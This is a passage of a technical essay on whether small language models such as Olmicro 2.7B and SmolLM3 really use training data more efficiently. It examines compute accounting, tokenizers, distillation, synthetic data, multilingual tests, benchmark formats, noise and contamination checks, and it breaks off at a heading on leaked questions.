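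Further training can close some of the gap in mathematics. Olmicro 2.7B scored 1.5% on AIME 2026 before Ai2 fine-tuned it on worked reasoning and 35% afterward, so the result depends on the fine-tuning as well as on pretraining. Qwen3.5 4B, a larger and newer Alibaba model, scored 38.9%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between the two models is about one problem.

Qwen3.5 has a clearer advantage with long inputs. At 32,000 tokens, Olmicro beats many base models of its size on tests of finding and using information in long texts. But newer models with a similar mixture of layers, including Qwen3.5, score higher overall on these tests, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026).

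### Olmo 3 and the sixfold claim

The difference in training tokens is larger between Olmo 3 and Qwen3. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 7B on about 6 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion. If careful curation could make up for training on one sixth as many tokens, the Olmo 3 7B base model should perform nearly as well as the Qwen3 8B base model.

Ai2 did not advertise such a result when it announced Olmo 3. In the announcement, Ettinger and colleagues claimed to have the best 32-billion-parameter base model and the best "Western" 7-billion-parameter models for reasoning and following instructions. They made no equivalent claim for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and "Western" excludes Qwen from the comparison for the tuned models.

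Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter thinking model, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, used one-sixth as many tokens as Qwen3. This is the best-known statement about Olmo 3's token budget, but it doesn't apply to the 7-billion-parameter base model, and the 32-billion-parameter model is far larger than the small models considered here.

The sixfold difference is in pretraining tokens, but the tests measure the finished models, which both developers trained further in several stages using large amounts of worked reasoning and feedback. Isolating the effect of pretraining data would require comparing the two base models, but Alibaba has not released a base version of Qwen3 32B. This also makes the claim to the best 32-billion-parameter base model easier to defend, because the most obvious rival is missing.

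Ai2's larger model, Olmo 3 7B, averages 60.4 across five cluster scores after training on long texts, about 4 points above Ai2's Olmicro 2.7B. In open answers, it scores 72.5 to Olmicro's 68.6. Olmo 3 7B was trained on only about 15% more tokens but has more than two and a half times as many parameters. The comparison is approximate, because Ai2 tested the two models a year apart and may have changed its software in the meantime.

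### Models with still smaller token budgets

OLMo 2 1B seems to be an exception to the usual weakness in mathematics. Ai2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens, less than a quarter as many as Qwen2.5, yet Data Phoenix's *AI2's OLMo 2 1B model rivals offerings from leading tech firms* reports that it beats Qwen2.5-1.5B on the mathematics test GSM8K. It also beats Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on that test, and it beats all three models on others, including DROP, IFEval and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

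These results appear to come from tuned models, since IFEval and the safety tests in the same list make little sense for a base model. The scores therefore include the effect of Ai2's tuning, which could raise GSM8K scores substantially, as it did for Llama 3.2 1B. The result shows that a model trained on relatively few tokens can still do well in arithmetic. It is much weaker evidence that Ai2's pretraining data improved arithmetic more than Alibaba's did.

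One of the model's developers, natolambert, was also unsure why it did so well. *OLMo 2 1B training lessons* suggests that small models may benefit from different training methods, including older techniques that do not work well at larger scales. Another possibility is that Google and Meta weakened their smallest models' performance on text by designing the wider families to handle images too, but neither explanation involves data curation.

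Puro-2B comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B but doesn't match it, after training on at most 1.4 trillion tokens, about a thirteenth as many as Qwen2.5. Its name implies that it has around a third more parameters, which would make up for part of the difference in tokens. IronLLM was trained on 6.2 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, nearly the same ratio as for Olmo 3.

At the low end of the range, *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a family of models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens. They are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The project examines how much performance careful architecture and engineering can recover on such a budget, so it mostly tests ways to save compute other than data curation. Among the late-2026 releases considered here, Olmicro matters more for this comparison, because it ties with SmolLM3 at about half the token budget.

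### Does the pattern hold for every ability?

SmolLM2's results against Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest that the model trained on fewer tokens does well on knowledge and common sense but falls behind in mathematics and code. Olmicro's results against Qwen2.5-3B look similar, as it leads by about 4 points in open answers but trails in mathematics and code. SmolLM3 appears to follow the same pattern against Qwen3-4B.

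However, all three rivals are Qwen models, so the pattern may reflect Alibaba's choice of data more than its token budgets. Across the three models in the SmolLM2 comparison, GSM8K scores rise with the number of training tokens, from 7.6 to 31.1 to 61.7. But Qwen was trained on only twice as many tokens as Llama and scored eight times as high. Doubling the amount of the same kind of text could not plausibly produce such a difference.

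Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM2 both made most of their progress in mathematics during a short late stage of training on specialised data. A developer can therefore change a model's mathematics score greatly while barely changing the total number of training tokens.

SmolLM3 was trained on almost the same number of tokens as SmolLM2, and the Qwen2.5 models they were compared with were both trained on 18 trillion. SmolLM2 scored only half as high as Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, but Hugging Face describes SmolLM3 as competitive in mathematics and coding with models of its own size, including Qwen2.5-3B. SmolLM3's mathematics datasets were larger and better than SmolLM2's and were introduced earlier in training. SmolLM3 also had more parameters than SmolLM2, but Qwen2.5-3B also had more than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

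The advantage in knowledge does not hold on every test. SmolLM2 trails Qwen2.5-1.5B on Natural Questions, and its largest leads are on two tests where Llama also beats Qwen. Ai2's tests of larger models show a similar weakness in Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 64.5 on open answers, the lowest of the three published scores. Alibaba may have accepted somewhat weaker recall and reading in exchange for stronger mathematics and code. If so, the apparent success of the models trained on fewer tokens comes partly from comparing them with a model trained with different priorities.

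Olmicro and SmolLM3 are the best test of whether the pattern depends on Qwen, because neither is a Qwen model and one was trained on less than half as many tokens as the other. Their overall scores are almost equal, and outside open answers Olmicro trails by a combined total of only about 2 points across four clusters. A gap as large as the 31 points between SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K would probably show in those figures, unless Olmicro had an equally large lead elsewhere.

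## Why token counts are not a fair measure of training

Olmicro 2.7B and SmolLM3 3B have nearly the same average score, although Ai2 trained Olmicro on 47% as many tokens. The gap in estimated compute is slightly wider. By the $6ND$ rule, training Olmicro took about 0.85 × 10²³ operations, 42% of the roughly 2.0 × 10²³ for SmolLM3.

The token and compute ratios are close here because the models are similar in size, but in other comparisons they are far apart. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (Carranza, Mentzer, Monti and colleagues, 2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter model that DatologyAI trained on 1 trillion tokens with LFM2.5-1.2B, which Liquid AI trained on 28 trillion. The token ratio is 28 to 1, but the compute ratio is only about 11 to 1, because DatologyAI's model is two and a half times as large. The paper also states that SmolLM3 used an order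 of magnitude more compute than DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model. The token ratio between those two models is 11 to 1, but the compute ratio in the paper's table is only 4 to 1.

Unique tokens are harder to compare. English web pages supplied about 7.7 trillion of SmolLM3's tokens. If they came from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, as SmolLM2's did, at most 5.1 trillion of them were unique, and the whole run had at most about 8.5 trillion unique tokens. Ai2 also repeats text. Olmo 3's mix of 5.9 trillion tokens contained roughly 3.7 trillion unique ones, and the same proportion would give Olmicro about 3.3 trillion. On these rough assumptions, Olmicro still trained on less than half as many unique tokens as SmolLM3.

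Token and operation counts also don't reflect which datasets were available when each model was trained. Ai2 released Olmicro almost 17 months after SmolLM3 and could use newer datasets. At the average pace that Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025, newer corpora alone would cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 1.8 in that time, although they measured it using tiny training runs. That gain would come from data, but more from progress across the field than from Ai2's particular choices.

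The two developers also chose their own optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters) and learning-rate schedules. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one recent change to a well-tuned optimiser gave the same loss with 16% less compute.

### How much the architecture contributes

The largest known difference between the two models is that four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent. An attention layer can draw directly on every earlier token when it processes a new one. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates after each token, which takes less memory on long texts.

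Ai2 replaced three quarters of Olmo 3 7B's attention layers with recurrent ones and kept most of the training setup the same, to measure how much data the change saves. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that the new model reached the original's loss on Common Crawl text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks, the saving ranged from 19% to 58%.

If the same savings applied to Olmicro, a conventional model would need about 8.1 trillion tokens to match its loss and 10.3 trillion to match its MMLU score. SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion. The recurrent layers, rather than better data, could therefore explain most of the gap in token counts.

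That estimate is uncertain because the saving seems to depend on model size. *Olmo Hybrid* projects from controlled runs with up to about 1 billion parameters that a conventional model needs 1.32 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.57 times at 3 billion and 1.68 times at 7 billion. The 95% confidence interval at 3 billion runs from 1.11 to 2.50. Olmicro's training would then be equivalent to training a conventional model on 5.8 to 13.2 trillion tokens, so the architecture might explain almost none of the gap or all of it. The projection is also for a loss that a 3-billion-parameter model reaches within 100 billion tokens, which is very early in a run like Olmicro's.

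After pretraining, the hybrid model led Olmo 3 7B in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) and on multiple-choice questions, but trailed it in code (17.1 to 19.6) and on open-answer questions (66.8 to 68.5). It led on all five groups of tests only after midtraining, for which Ai2 had also changed the batch size and merged two runs.

### Tokens and bytes

Two developers can train on exactly the same text and report different token counts. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and each one has its own vocabulary of words and word fragments. Take the sentence "The tyre deflated overnight." A tokenizer with a large vocabulary might split it into five tokens:

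The | tyre | deflated | overnight | .

One with a smaller vocabulary might need eight:

The | ty | re | def | lated | over | night | .

Two tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If one splits a 28-byte sentence into 5 tokens and another splits it into 8, they average 5.6 and 3.5 bytes per token. If those averages held across a whole corpus, a trillion tokens would contain 60% more text with the first tokenizer than with the second.

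Bytes are therefore a better unit for comparing how much text two models were trained on. They work best within one language, because a character in the Hindi or Bengali script takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

Real tokenizers probably differ by only a few per cent on English prose, far too little to explain a twofold gap like the one between Olmicro and SmolLM3. The differences can be much larger in other languages. Carranza and colleagues list the number of pages and tokens for each language in FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual web corpus, counted with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The average Bengali page has about 2,500 tokens and the average Hindi page about 1,100. Much of this difference probably arises because the tokenizer splits Bengali words into smaller pieces, though Bengali pages may also be somewhat longer.

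A larger vocabulary also saves compute because the model processes fewer tokens for the same text. But it requires a larger embedding table, which matters most in a small model. In Llama 3.2 1B, this table holds about 260 million of the 1.23 billion parameters.

### Hidden teachers

Some small models get part of their ability from larger models, whose training is not included in the small models' token counts. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning a trained model with 8 billion parameters, which means removing its less useful parts. The small model therefore began with some of what the larger one had learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than ten times the 0.7 × 10²³ that the $6ND$ rule gives for Llama 3.2 1B.

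Meta then used distillation to recover performance lost in the pruning. In ordinary pretraining, the only target is the token that came next in the text, such as "flat" after "the tyre went". In distillation, a teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token, so the student model also learns that "soft" would have been plausible and "green" would not. The student can therefore learn more from the same number of tokens.

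Running a teacher model also takes compute. Training a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B on one token takes about 7.4 billion operations. Running an 8-billion-parameter teacher on the same token takes another 16 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes 140 billion. Meta used teachers of both sizes. It could have saved their outputs and reused them for its 3-billion-parameter model, which would split that compute between the two models, but distillation may still have taken more compute than the rest of Llama 3.2 1B's training.

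Google distilled its small Gemma 3 models as well, so their token budgets are misleading in the same way.

Ai2 excluded distilled models when it compared Olmicro's compute with that of other models. This avoids an unfair comparison, but Olmicro's strong position therefore applies only among models trained without a teacher model.

### Counting the compute spent on data

Synthetic text is a less direct way of learning from a larger model, and the $6ND$ rule leaves out the compute needed to write it. Suppose a generator with $N_g$ parameters writes text for a model with $N$ parameters. Writing a token takes about $2N_g$ operations, and training on it once takes about $6N$. Writing the text therefore takes more compute than training on it when

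$$N_g > 3N$$

For a 3-billion-parameter model, the threshold is a generator with 9 billion parameters. If the generator must first process a source page as long as its output, the threshold falls to 4.5 billion.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the 20-trillion-token corpus that Carranza and colleagues describe. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, generating them alone would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, seven times as many as training DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model. But that model trained on a random twentieth of the corpus, so its share would be about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which would add roughly a third to its training compute. The figures that Carranza and colleagues use to compare models leave out the compute for generating data.

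Published figures for the compute used to generate synthetic text vary widely. Generation took almost two thirds of the GPU-hours that Pleias counted for one of its small SYNTH models, while generating the much larger FinePhrase dataset took less than 2% as much compute as training SmolLM2.

Grading pages takes little compute per token because the classifiers are small, but they process far more text than they keep. CuraWeb's 300-million-parameter quality model scored 34.2 billion pages. At a thousand tokens per page, that would take about 2 × 10²² operations, around a quarter of the compute used to train Olmicro 2.7B.

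It makes sense to divide the compute used to prepare a dataset among all the models trained on it. For a popular public dataset like FineWeb-Edu, each model's share is very small. It is harder to decide whether to include the compute used to train the teacher model. Including all of it would greatly raise the total for almost every recent small model, since even SmolLM2's web text depended on grades from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Leaving it out ignores the compute that went into the teacher's knowledge. Developers could at least name their teacher models and report the compute for generation and grading separately.

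Dollar costs are also an incomplete measure. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for about $6,900 and estimate that reproducing SmolLM3 would cost $719,000, over 100 times as much. SmolLM3 used only 8 times as many tokens and 12 times as much compute. Most of the remaining difference comes from Puro-2B's use of cheaper consumer GPUs and faster, less precise arithmetic. Puro-2B also scored lower, averaging 57.8 on 15 tests, compared with 65.9 for SmolLM3. The $6,900 covers only the GPU hours spent on training. Luo and colleagues relied mainly on quality scores that came with existing datasets, so other organisations had already paid for much of the curation.

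### Languages that English tests ignore

About 12% of the tokens Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on, or 1.3 trillion, were in languages other than English. The remaining 9.9 trillion or so were English, code and mathematics. Olmicro's token budget is at most 53% of that remainder, compared with 47% of SmolLM3's full total.

The correction is probably larger for Qwen3, whose 36 trillion tokens cover 119 languages and dialects. If 30% of those tokens were in languages other than English, Qwen3-4B would have been trained on about 2.6 times as many tokens of English, code and mathematics as SmolLM3, compared with 3.2 times as many tokens overall.

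An English benchmark doesn't measure how well a model handles other languages. The table shows results that Carranza and colleagues report on Spanish versions of three tests. Belebele tests reading comprehension.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | ARC | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 1T | 46 | 63 | 62 |
| DatologyAI 8B | 1T | 55 | 73 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9T | 47 | 56 | 56 |
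| SmolLM3 3B | 11T | 53 | 66 | 62 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 28T | 50 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36T | 67 | 86 | 85 |

Qwen3-4B leads SmolLM3 by 14 to 23 points in Spanish, although Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on Spanish. Some of this lead must come from Qwen3-4B's larger size and general ability. But anyone comparing the two models' token budgets by English scores alone would miss the lead.

Subtracting every non-English token would overcorrect, because training in one language can help with another. Carranza and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same curated English text and text in a second language. Curating the second-language text as well raised scores on English tests for 12 of 13 languages, by 1.2% on average in relative terms.

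Carranza and colleagues compare models by the number of training tokens in each language. They estimate that Meta trained Llama 3.2 on roughly 100 billion tokens for each of its additional languages, while DatologyAI's models had only about 6 billion. DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model still beats Llama 3.2 3B on the same two of three tests in both Spanish and Portuguese. They conclude that their curation makes the data for each language orders of magnitude more efficient.

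There are good reasons to doubt a figure that large. DatologyAI sells data curation, and the counts for its rivals are estimates, some made with different tokenizers. More importantly, the model trained on more than 900 billion tokens outside the multilingual data. A science question in Spanish tests knowledge of science as well as Spanish, and the model could have learned the science in English. The Spanish scores therefore depend on far more than 6 billion tokens. Even in Carranza and colleagues' figures, SmolLM3 beats the 3-billion-parameter model on Spanish MMLU and ARC.

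### Diminishing returns

Halving a token budget matters much less late in training than early on. *Olmo Hybrid* includes a formula of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues', fitted to conventional transformers on Ai2's recent data:

$$L = 1.65 + \frac{108.83}{N^{0.252}} + \frac{83.45}{D^{0.213}}$$

For a model with 3 billion parameters, it gives the following losses.

| Training tokens | Predicted loss |
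|---|---|
| 60 billion | 2.518 |
| 120 billion | 2.460 |
| 5.6 trillion | 2.256 |
| 11.2 trillion | 2.234 |

Doubling the training data from 60 to 120 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.058. A doubling from 5.6 to 11.2 trillion takes more than 90 times as many additional tokens and lowers the loss by only 0.022, or about 1%.

The formula comes from runs with at most 160 tokens per parameter, whereas 11.2 trillion tokens is about 3,700 per parameter. The formula has been reasonably accurate outside that range. Its prediction for Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, was within 0.3% of the actual loss.

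Benchmark scores can flatten in the same way. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B in two phases, the first on 439 billion tokens. They then continued from the same checkpoint with several different budgets for the second phase and fitted a cost law to the results:

$$P = a + b\log_2(C - C_1)$$

The first phase of training cost about $1,840. Costs derived from the law relating total cost to the average score on 15 tests imply that each doubling of spending on the second phase adds roughly one point. A run costing $4,400 averaged 55.5 after about 0.9 trillion tokens, just above the 55.1 of Qwen2-1.5B, which was trained on 7 trillion. Doubling the second phase to 960 billion tokens raised the score only to 56.0.

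Changing the order of the text had a larger effect. Luo and colleagues trained another model on the same second-phase data, but moved the pages with higher quality scores towards the end, and it averaged 57.2. When they also held the learning rate constant near the end and averaged six late checkpoints, the score reached 57.8. By the cost law, matching these results with randomly ordered data would take 1.65 and 2.40 times as much training, respectively. They caution that test questions in the later data may explain some of the gain from ordering, but an advantage remained after they fine-tuned the models on the same data.

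They describe the law as specific to their recipe, but it illustrates a general problem with claims about saved tokens. When scores rise this slowly with more tokens, a gain of less than 2 points translates into a saving of more than half the budget. An error of half a point in the average score would change the equivalent second-phase budget by about 40%. If scores for models like Olmicro and SmolLM3 rise as slowly, they could tie even if their token efficiency differed greatly.

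### Testing the data alone

A fair test of training data uses the same architecture, model size, tokenizer, compute, optimiser, schedule and evaluation for every dataset. Each run also needs to be long enough to repeat the dataset as much as it would be repeated in practice.

DataComp-LM, the 2024 project behind the DCLM dataset, turned this kind of test into a competition. The organisers supplied a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, along with fixed training code and a fixed set of evaluations. In the filtering track, entrants had to select their data from the pool, while in the mixing track they could add other sources. The competition had five compute levels, with models from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters. At each level, all entrants trained the same model on the same number of tokens, so they could improve their scores only by improving the data.

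The competition made filters much easier to compare, but its runs used only 20 or 40 tokens per parameter, too few to show the drawbacks of strict filtering.

More recently, Carranza and colleagues ran a similar test on multilingual data. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages, changing only the data. The baseline used random samples from DCLM and FineWeb2. Replacing the English half with DatologyAI's curated text raised scores in the other languages by 3.9% on average, and curating both halves raised them by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so 16.9% would raise a score of 40 to about 47.

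This is a large effect, especially because the baseline data came from DCLM and FineWeb2, which were already heavily filtered. But DatologyAI was testing its own product, and the runs were again short, at 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the gain also came from curating languages that have had much less attention than English and probably had more room for improvement.

In comparable tests on English data, the effect of better data depends mainly on the quality of the baseline. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM gave nearly the same average score in the SmolLM2 experiments. CuraWeb beat DCLM by about 2 points after 1 trillion tokens, and BeyondWeb beat the lightly curated RedPajama by almost 7 points. If doubling the tokens adds only about a point, as in the Puro-2B runs, even a 2-point advantage from better data would make up for training on half as much text. Better data could therefore explain why Olmicro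 tied with SmolLM3, but Olmicro's recurrent layers could also explain it.

Training Olmicro's architecture and SmolLM3's on each of the two data mixtures would take four runs and could separate the two explanations. The data and code for both models are public. At the scale of Ai2's smallest Olmicro, each run would take only about a day on one machine.

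## Test formats, noise and contamination

On the coding test HumanEval, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 17.6% in Marin's evaluation, which used a popular evaluation program with its default settings, and 62.1% in Ettinger and colleagues', which used Ai2's own program. The ranking also depends on the program. OLMo 2 32B scores 23.8% in Marin's evaluation, ahead of Gemma, but 29.4% with Ai2's program, less than half of Gemma's score. Most gaps between small models trained on different amounts of text are far smaller than the difference between Gemma's two scores.

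### Cloze and multiple-choice formats

A test can present the question "Which gas do plants absorb from the air during photosynthesis?", with four possible answers, in two formats. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The software adds each answer in turn and measures the probability the model assigns to its text. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four answers with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The table shows invented figures for a lightly trained model.

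| Answer | Cloze: probability of the text | Multiple choice: probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| B. Carbon dioxide | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| C. Nitrogen | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| D. Helium | 0.001 | 0.20 |

The model answers the question correctly in the cloze format because it has learned from ordinary text to associate photosynthesis with carbon dioxide. It gets the same question wrong in the multiple-choice format because it assigns slightly more probability to the letter A. To do better, it would have to compare the options, pick one and match it to its letter, and most web text contains few examples of this. A model that picks the same letter for almost every question scores about 25% on a four-option test, regardless of what it has learned about the subject.

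In cloze scoring, long answers tend to be less probable than short ones because they contain more tokens. The software therefore often divides the logarithm of each answer's probability by the answer's length, and this can change which answer scores highest. Ai2 divides by the number of characters for HellaSwag but doesn't correct for length on WinoGrande.

SmolLM2 took a long time to learn the multiple-choice format. Ben Allal and colleagues report that its MMLU score in this format was 29.6% after 6 trillion tokens, 38.0% after 8 trillion, 42.5% after 10 trillion and 48.9% at the end of training. The first score is a little above chance, but the clear rise came between 6 and 8 trillion tokens. The cloze score on MMLU seemed to level off over the same period, so much of the later improvement probably came from learning to use the answer letters rather than new knowledge.

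The format also explains why a test model of SmolLM2's size scored 37.5% on MMLU after training on only 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while SmolLM2 itself scored 29.6% after 6 trillion tokens. The 37.5% was almost certainly a cloze score. A model trained on fewer tokens can therefore score much lower in one format than in the other, unless its developer has added exam-style text.

### Written answers

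Scores on tests that require a short written answer also depend on format. Scoring software usually compares the answer with a list of accepted ones and gives credit for shared words, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can lose most of the marks. To examine this, Ettinger and colleagues turned five such tests into multiple-choice versions, with GPT-4o writing the wrong options. One of the five, CoQA, consists of conversations about a passage of text.

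| Test | Olmo 3 7B, written | Qwen2.5 7B, written | Olmo 3 7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 71.5 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Jeopardy | 60.4 | 63.0 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| Natural Questions | 32.6 | 31.2 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| SQuAD | 93.5 | 87.0 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| CoQA | 72.8 | 40.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

Olmo 3 leads by 10.5 points on average when the models write their answers and trails by 1.7 points when they choose from a list. Choosing is easier, and SQuAD leaves little room for differences in that format. But on CoQA, Olmo 3 leads by 32 points on the written version and trails by 1 point on the multiple-choice version, so the 32-point lead can hardly reflect reading ability. Gemma 3 27B is a more extreme case, scoring 12.4% on the written version of CoQA and 95.8% on the multiple-choice version.

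Olmo 3's midtraining data included examples of the expected answer style, in 3 billion tokens of reading questions that a Qwen model wrote about Wikipedia passages. The questions followed rules based on the instructions given to human test writers. In a short trial, this kind of data raised the average for written answers by nearly 2 points, mostly on DROP, SQuAD and CoQA. Olmicro's 4-point lead over Qwen2.5-3B on open answers may therefore partly reflect answer style, which makes it weaker evidence of a gap in knowledge.

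### The MMLU-Pro reversal

SmolLM2 scores higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU-Pro before tuning but lower afterward. Ben Allal and colleagues report 19.4% for the base version of SmolLM2 and 13.7% for that of Qwen. The tuned versions score 19.3% and 24.2%, respectively.

Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing gets a little over 10% right, and Qwen's base model scored only slightly higher. Tuning raised its score by 10.5 points but left SmolLM2's unchanged. Because tuning mostly changes how a model answers, it is unlikely to have taught Qwen that much law, chemistry and economics. The base model probably had most of this knowledge already, but its score did not reflect it under the test's settings.

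Both comparisons used the same software and gave no solved examples for MMLU-Pro, so a base model had to infer the task from the question alone. Larger Qwen base models do well when given five solved examples in multiple-choice format. Ettinger and colleagues report 48.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 37.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37.3% for Olmo 3 7B, so the Qwen family does not appear to be weak on this test before tuning.

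Another possibility is that Alibaba's tuning included a lot of multiple-choice practice, in which case the tuned score overstates Qwen's knowledge. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and both may be partly true. Under either explanation, SmolLM2's 6-point lead among base models is poor evidence that it has more knowledge. Rerunning both base models with five examples would be an easy way to check, since anyone can download them.

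Answer formatting can reduce a benchmark score to zero. In one of Ai2's midtraining trials, the instruction data contained special markers for the start and end of each message. The model learned to print these markers, so the scoring software could no longer read its answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0. When Ai2 replaced the markers with ordinary text, the score was 46.0%.

### How large a gap means something

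Some of the difference between two scores is luck, even when the format is the same. If a model can answer a share $p$ of all questions of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For two equally good models that score near 50%, the table gives the gap that chance would exceed only about one time in twenty.

| Test | Questions | Gap needed (points) |
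|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 25 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 1 |

These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Still, SmolLM2's 2.2-point lead over Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenBookQA could easily be chance, while Qwen's leads of 14.6 points on HumanEval and 30.6 points on GSM8K are too large to be chance.

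A larger test does not remove the randomness in training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that its score on the harder ARC set varied by up to 1.7 points. The model was barely changing by then, so stopping training slightly earlier or later could have noticeably changed the reported result. They also trained 20 more models of this size, varying either the random starting parameters or the order of the data. Tests that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the late checkpoints of a single run, so one run is enough to estimate the noise.

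They judge whether a test is useful by dividing its signal by its noise. Signal is the largest score gap between any two models of similar compute, divided by the models' average score. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores of one model's late checkpoints, divided by those checkpoints' average score. Suppose a group of models scores between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%, and one model's late checkpoints also average 45%. If the checkpoints' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ratio is 20, and the test separates the models well. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the ratio is only 4.

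In tests on the *DataDecide* models, a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models' scores correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Signal alone and noise alone were both poor predictors of this accuracy. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but models trained on different corpora score so close together that their ranking is still unreliable.

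### How OlmoBaseEval handles noise

Ai2 designed OlmoBaseEval around these findings. Ettinger and colleagues collected about 23,000 scores from 70 open-weight models and grouped tests that ranked the models similarly. They then moved a few tests by hand so that each group had a consistent format. Cloze tests ranked models much as written-answer tests did, while multiple-choice tests ranked them differently. OlmoBaseEval therefore counts HellaSwag and WinoGrande, both scored as cloze tests, among its open-answer tests.

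Averaging a group of test scores reduces noise because their random errors partly cancel. If five scores have unrelated errors of the same size, the error in their average is smaller by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five.

Averaging isn't enough for small experiments, so OlmoBaseEval has an easier version scored in bits per byte, a measure Ai2 also uses to choose data mixtures. Scores on this version already improve visibly among models with 190 million parameters, and its rankings tend to match the main tests' rankings at larger sizes.

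Ettinger and colleagues also estimated the noise of each test from the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model, and the signal from ten outside models trained with similar compute. They made several changes as a result:

- They used full test sets where available, having previously used samples of 1,000 questions.
- They had the model attempt each coding problem more times, up to 32 for HumanEval.
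- They reported CruxEval, which asks for the input or output of a program, separately from the coding average because its noise would have dominated.
- They dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between mostly saying yes and mostly saying no.

Hugging Face lists BoolQ among the tests on which SmolLM3 comes first or second. By Ai2's reasoning, that result should count for very little.

### The gap between Olmicro and SmolLM3

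On the five-group average, SmolLM3 leads Olmicro 2.7B by 0.2 points. Results from Ai2's larger models give some idea of how much such an average can vary by chance. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining for Olmo 3 32B twice with different random seeds and merged the results. In mathematics, the merged model scored 2.9 points higher than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. A 1.3-point difference in one group alone moves a five-group average by 0.26 points, more than SmolLM3's lead.

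If each group score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, the average of five groups varies by about 0.3 points and the difference between two models by about 0.4. A gap would then need to be roughly 1 point to be meaningful. The 0.7 is an assumption, since neither developer trained its model several times, but 0.2 points is so far below the threshold that a more exact estimate would hardly matter.

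The tied scores therefore don't show that either model is better, but they are consistent with a true gap of half a point in either direction.

### Searching for leaked questions

Contamination is harder to measure than noise. Web crawls pick up pages that quote test questions, and collections of exercises sometimes include whole tests. Held warns that even the "train" split of a public dataset may contain a benchmark's test set.

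The usual defence against contamination is to break every test question into runs of 13 consecutive words and search the training data for the same runs. Marin removes every document with a match, which came to about 0.05% of the tokens in its collection. For SmolLM2's mathematics data, Hugging Face used a milder rule that also required the longest sequence of words in common to reach 60% of the length. This keeps pages that only share a stock phrase with a test.

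Ai2 built a more flexible tool for Olmo 3. It samples short word sequences from each training document and, when one appears in a test question, expands the search in both directions, tolerating up to ten mismatches. It then calculates an overlap score:

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in T \cap E} w(x)}{\sum_{x \in E} w(x)}$$

Here $E$ is the set of word sequences in the test question, $T$ is the set in the training passage, and the weight $w(x)$ is higher for rare sequences, so a shared phrase like "how many apples does she have" counts for less than a shared unusual name. The tool also checks whether the answer appears nearby and requires a closer match for short questions. Ettinger and colleagues focused on the midtraining and long-text data because other research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

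Both Nvidia's synthetic text and Flan, a popular collection of instruction data, contained test material, often as complete test or validation sets with filler text between the fields. The decontamination tool removed over 60,000 training examples from DROP alone. Its first version had missed SQuAD and handled DROP incorrectly, which shows how easily such a check can fail unnoticed.

### What leaks do to scores

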